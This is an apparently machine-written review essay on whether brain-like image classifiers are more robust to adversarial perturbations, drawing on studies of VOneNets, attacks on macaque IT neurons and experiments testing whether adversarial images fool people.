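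Some individual tests correlated with robustness much more strongly than the averages did. Among the neural tests, the strongest correlations included those for the V1 and V2 (the next visual area) tests that use responses to textures. The V1 result, obtained with a stronger attack, supports the 2020 finding, although the neural data seem to come from the same recordings. Robustness is therefore only weakly related to brain similarity in general, but fairly strongly related to this measure of similarity to early visual areas, at least for very small perturbations.

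Hoak and colleagues left out seven VOneNets because AutoAttack would not run on them, and suggested that gradient masking might have inflated those networks' earlier scores. But a failed run cannot show that masking inflated the scores, and PGD with averaged gradients does work on VOneNets.

### Does similarity to the brain cause robustness?

Causation could also run the other way, from robustness to similarity with the brain. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (2022) reports that adversarial training made two architectures better at predicting V1 responses and brought their preferred spatial frequencies closer to those of V1 cells. The networks were trained without neural data, so their greater similarity to V1 was a by-product of training for robustness. A shared preference for coarser patterns might produce both the robustness and the similarity.

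VOneNets are a better test because their designers set out to imitate V1. Removing the noise from a VOneNet hardly changed its V1 score but took away most of its robustness, and Dapello and colleagues acknowledged that they could not fully explain the relationship. Piper and colleagues found that EVNets, which add a model of the retina and thalamus, were more robust than VOneNets but predicted V1 responses less well. EVNets matched V1 better on another measure, which compares properties such as the size of the area each cell responds to, so the answer depends on which measure of similarity a researcher chooses.

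A more direct method is to train a network to match brain recordings and then test whether it becomes more robust. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) did this in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, using recordings from the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last main stage of the pathway that monkeys use to recognise objects. The networks became more robust to adversarial attacks, and their behaviour became more like people's. This is the best evidence that similarity to the brain can cause robustness, because the researchers changed the similarity themselves.

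Two studies from 2026 continue this approach. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* also reports that guidance from neural data made networks more robust. Blurring or filtering the training pictures gave no such gain, so a preference for coarse patterns is probably not the whole explanation. *Monkey upload* matches networks to several stages of the macaque visual cortex instead of V1 alone. It argues that V1 is a poor guide on its own because V1 cells respond to simple edges and bars and are therefore very sensitive to slight changes in a picture.

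Training on neural data also constrains a network, which can make it more robust whatever the data contain. To rule this out, an experimenter could train a second network on the same recordings after shuffling which recording goes with which picture. If only the correctly matched recordings improved robustness, the improvement would have to come from information in the neural responses.

Adversarial training does not reliably make networks more like the later visual areas. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compares networks with recordings from monkeys' V4 and IT, which comes after V4. Nine adversarially trained networks were no more similar to the monkeys than ordinary networks were, although adversarial training had made them much less similar to the ordinary networks. By contrast, *How well do models of visual cortex generalize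 to out of distribution* (2024) found that, of the measures of generalisation it considered, only adversarial robustness predicted how well a network matched neural responses to naturalistic pictures. The studies measure similarity differently, which could explain the disagreement.

These results suggest that some neural data can make a network more robust, but that a high similarity score is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness.

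### Attacks on monkey neurons

A perfect copy of the brain's cells might not be especially robust either. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, attacked 21 recording sites in monkey IT. They defined a site's sensitivity as

s(ε) = max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| / σ

averaged over many pictures x. Here r is the site's response, δ the perturbation, and σ the standard deviation of the site's responses to unaltered pictures. Dividing by σ makes it possible to compare a brain cell's firing rate with the output of an artificial unit.

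Guo and colleagues attacked a model of a monkey's brain because they couldn't compute gradients through the brain itself. They took an adversarially trained ResNet50, gave it one output per recording site, and used PGD to find pictures that should change each output. A monkey saw each picture for 100 milliseconds while electrodes recorded the responses. The team then retrained the model on those responses and used it to make better perturbations for the next session. At an L2 budget of 1, the perturbations changed the responses 2.7 times as much on the last of the six days as on the second.

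Units near the end of an ordinary ResNet50 were about ten times as sensitive as the IT sites, but units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive. The gap between the IT sites and these two networks may be larger than measured, because the attack on the monkey relied on an imperfect model, while the attacks on the networks used exact gradients and 100 random starts.

These perturbations were in the range relevant to robustness research. Changing every value in a 224×224 picture by 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 12, and Guo and colleagues used budgets from 1 to 10. At a budget of about 2.5, altered pictures from the class that a site responded to least could produce as strong a response as pictures from its preferred class. At 10, the average response reached 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for preferred classes. When 50 people tried to tell altered pictures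 from originals at a budget of 1, they were right 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) describes later experiments on three monkeys, in which the team steered chosen sites while leaving their neighbours almost unchanged. In one group of seven sites, they raised the responses of three targets by 3.5 to 5.4 standard deviations with nearly invisible changes. They also imitated eye movements by showing eight crops of each scene in turn, for about 180 milliseconds each, and still produced a recognisable pattern of activity. Moving the eyes therefore does not by itself protect these cells. But the attack used a different perturbation for each crop, and the team's model predicted that no single fixed perturbation would work on every picture,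 so a real attacker would have to know where the monkey was going to look.

Perception seems stable even though single cells are this sensitive. Guo and colleagues suggest that either perception is less stable than people think, or the brain corrects the errors by combining signals from many cells. The second explanation fits the finding that an attack can change the response at one site without affecting others, since one unusual response could have little effect on a later stage that pools hundreds of cells. The experiments cannot show which explanation is right because they measured neural responses, not what the monkeys recognised. They do suggest that copying the sensitivity of individual IT cells would make a network little more robust than ordinary adversarial training does.

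### Experiments on people

Three main experiments have tested whether attacks made for networks also affect people: Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*; Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*; and Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*.

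| Experiment | Participants | Viewing time | Budget | Task | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 38 | 63 or 71 ms, then a mask | L∞, 32/255 | Choose between two classes | Error rate 4 to 9 points above the control |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | About 390 in each of three experiments | Unlimited | L∞, 2/255 to 16/255 | Choose which of two altered copies looks more like a named class | 3 to 7 points above chance on average |
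| Gaziv and colleagues | 119 | 200 ms | L2, up to 30 | Choose among nine classes | At 30, about 90% of answers no longer the original class |

Elsayed and colleagues made perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, each behind a layer that imitated the blur of peripheral vision. They expected such perturbations to have the best chance of working on people too. A burst of random patterns followed each picture, to cut short any further processing. As a control, they turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its strength but stopped it from fooling networks. People made more mistakes with the upright version. (The size of the effect in the table comes from Veerabadran and colleagues, whose first experiment seems to use the same data.)

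Elsayed and colleagues also showed people pictures for which neither answer was right, such as an aeroplane when the choices were cat and dog, because a higher error rate might only mean that the perturbation had hidden something useful. The perturbation budget for these pictures was slightly larger, at 40/255. People chose the attacker's class more often than chance would predict, so the perturbation carried some information about that class.

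Veerabadran and colleagues tested smaller perturbations without rushing participants. In their clearest experiment, people saw two copies of the same picture, such as an omelette, with one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They chose which copy looked more like a cat on some trials and more like a truck on others. The original picture favoured neither copy because it was the same in both, and a general dislike of the more distorted copy could not explain why the answers changed with the question. At a perturbation size of 2/255, people chose the copy altered towards the named class 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make the perturbations.

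This design also avoids much of an earlier dispute. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reported that people could often predict how a machine would label odd pictures, including ones that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that this agreement was weak and fell to near chance when the choice of pictures and answers was controlled. People seemed to be making educated guesses from features such as colour, which is much harder to do when both pictures show the same omelette.

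Gaziv and colleagues found far larger effects in 2023 by using adversarially trained networks to generate the perturbations. At an L2 budget of 30, people chose the class the attacker wanted about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary ResNet50 had almost no effect on people. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference. People were still more robust than the networks, and disrupting their answers as much took about twice the budget.

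That L2 budget of 30, if spread evenly, would change every pixel value by about 20/255, which is two and a half times the usual limit for CIFAR images and five times the usual limit for ImageNet.

### Are people immune at 8/255?

People are not strictly immune to adversarial perturbations, because even a perturbation of 2/255 shifted their choices slightly. But a slight bias between two versions of an omelette picture is a much smaller effect than mistaking an omelette for a cat. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single attacked pictures, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255, whereas an undefended network gets nearly every picture wrong at 8/255. The usual assumption that people can still see the original class is therefore a good one for full-sized photographs and unlimited viewing time.

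However, these experiments give only an upper bound on human robustness. Every attack on people was a transfer attack, made on a network and then tried on a person. Such attacks often fail even between two networks. The attack on monkey cells became much stronger once Guo and colleagues adjusted it to the cells' responses, and they proposed a similar experiment with human judgements. An attack repeatedly adjusted to one person's answers would probably find larger effects than any reported so far, although people give far fewer answers per hour than a network and provide no gradients.

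Elsayed and colleagues argued that a brief glimpse of an image limits the signals that later visual areas send back to earlier ones, so the brain works more like an ordinary feedforward network. Their perturbations rarely fooled people who could look for longer. This feedback might make people more robust, or it might just make human vision different enough that attacks built on feedforward networks no longer transfer. Only the first explanation would be a reason to build feedback into networks.

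The comparison of architectures also counts against copying the brain's layout. Veerabadran and colleagues made perturbations with a convolutional network and with a transformer, then asked people which picture looked more like the target class. People more often chose the transformer's pictures, although convolutional networks are closer to the structure of the visual cortex. The transformer's perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and the transformer also relied more on shape when classifying.

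### Robust networks still disagree with people

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether adversarially trained networks, which have been used successfully to fool people, also classify pictures much as people do. They took four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional and two transformers, and searched for pictures that one network confidently assigned to one class and another network to a different class. An image generator produced the pictures, so most contained something like an object. The search used no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it.

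Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures. Each network matched people's answers on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to target it. An individual's answer matched the majority answer of the other people about 86% of the time. Agreement with the networks stayed near 50% even when all ten people gave the same answer.

Those figures had to average about 50% across the four networks, because two of the networks disagree about each picture and a person's answer always matches one of them. One network could still have matched people's answers much more often than the rest, but none did.

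The stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. Their answers matched those of individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues chose pictures on which robust networks disagree, so agreement on ordinary photographs would be higher. But the more robust of the 17 networks matched people no better than the less robust ones. This doesn't conflict with the 2023 results, because adversarial training controls a network's answers only near the training pictures, and the test pictures could be far from any photograph.

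### When an attack also changes what people see

The controlled experiments show that effects like those in Fort's lecture demonstration are real, but they do not show that a network is right whenever people give the same answer. Elsayed and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake, not as one on which a machine and a person disagree. They take the correct answer to be the label people gave the original picture and assume that a small perturbation does not change it. By this definition, someone who glimpses an altered picture of a spider and sees a snake has made a mistake, and so has a network that gives the same answer.

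The better reason to excuse a network's error is that the picture has changed so much that people with plenty of time no longer see the original class. A small bias, such as a 52% preference between two copies, is not enough, because perturbations this weak rarely change what people call the picture. If such a bias counted, errors under almost any attack could be excused.

At larger budgets, a classifier's changed answer is often excusable, because people's answers can change too. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, above an L2 size of about 20, an attacker can fool people by pasting in another object. In 2023, Gaziv and colleagues changed about 90% of people's answers using changes well above that size. Blending in a picture of the target class had almost no effect at the same budget, so the changes made with their networks were unusually effective for their size. Even so,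 a classifier that gives the new answer to such a picture may well be correct.

The problem can also arise at 8/255 for tiny CIFAR pictures, as Bartoldson and colleagues found when they looked at the pictures that had fooled their best network. The score for an unclear picture should depend on what careful viewers see. If they choose the network's new class, its answer is correct. If they still see the original class, the attack has succeeded. If they cannot decide, it is fairest to leave the picture out of the score.
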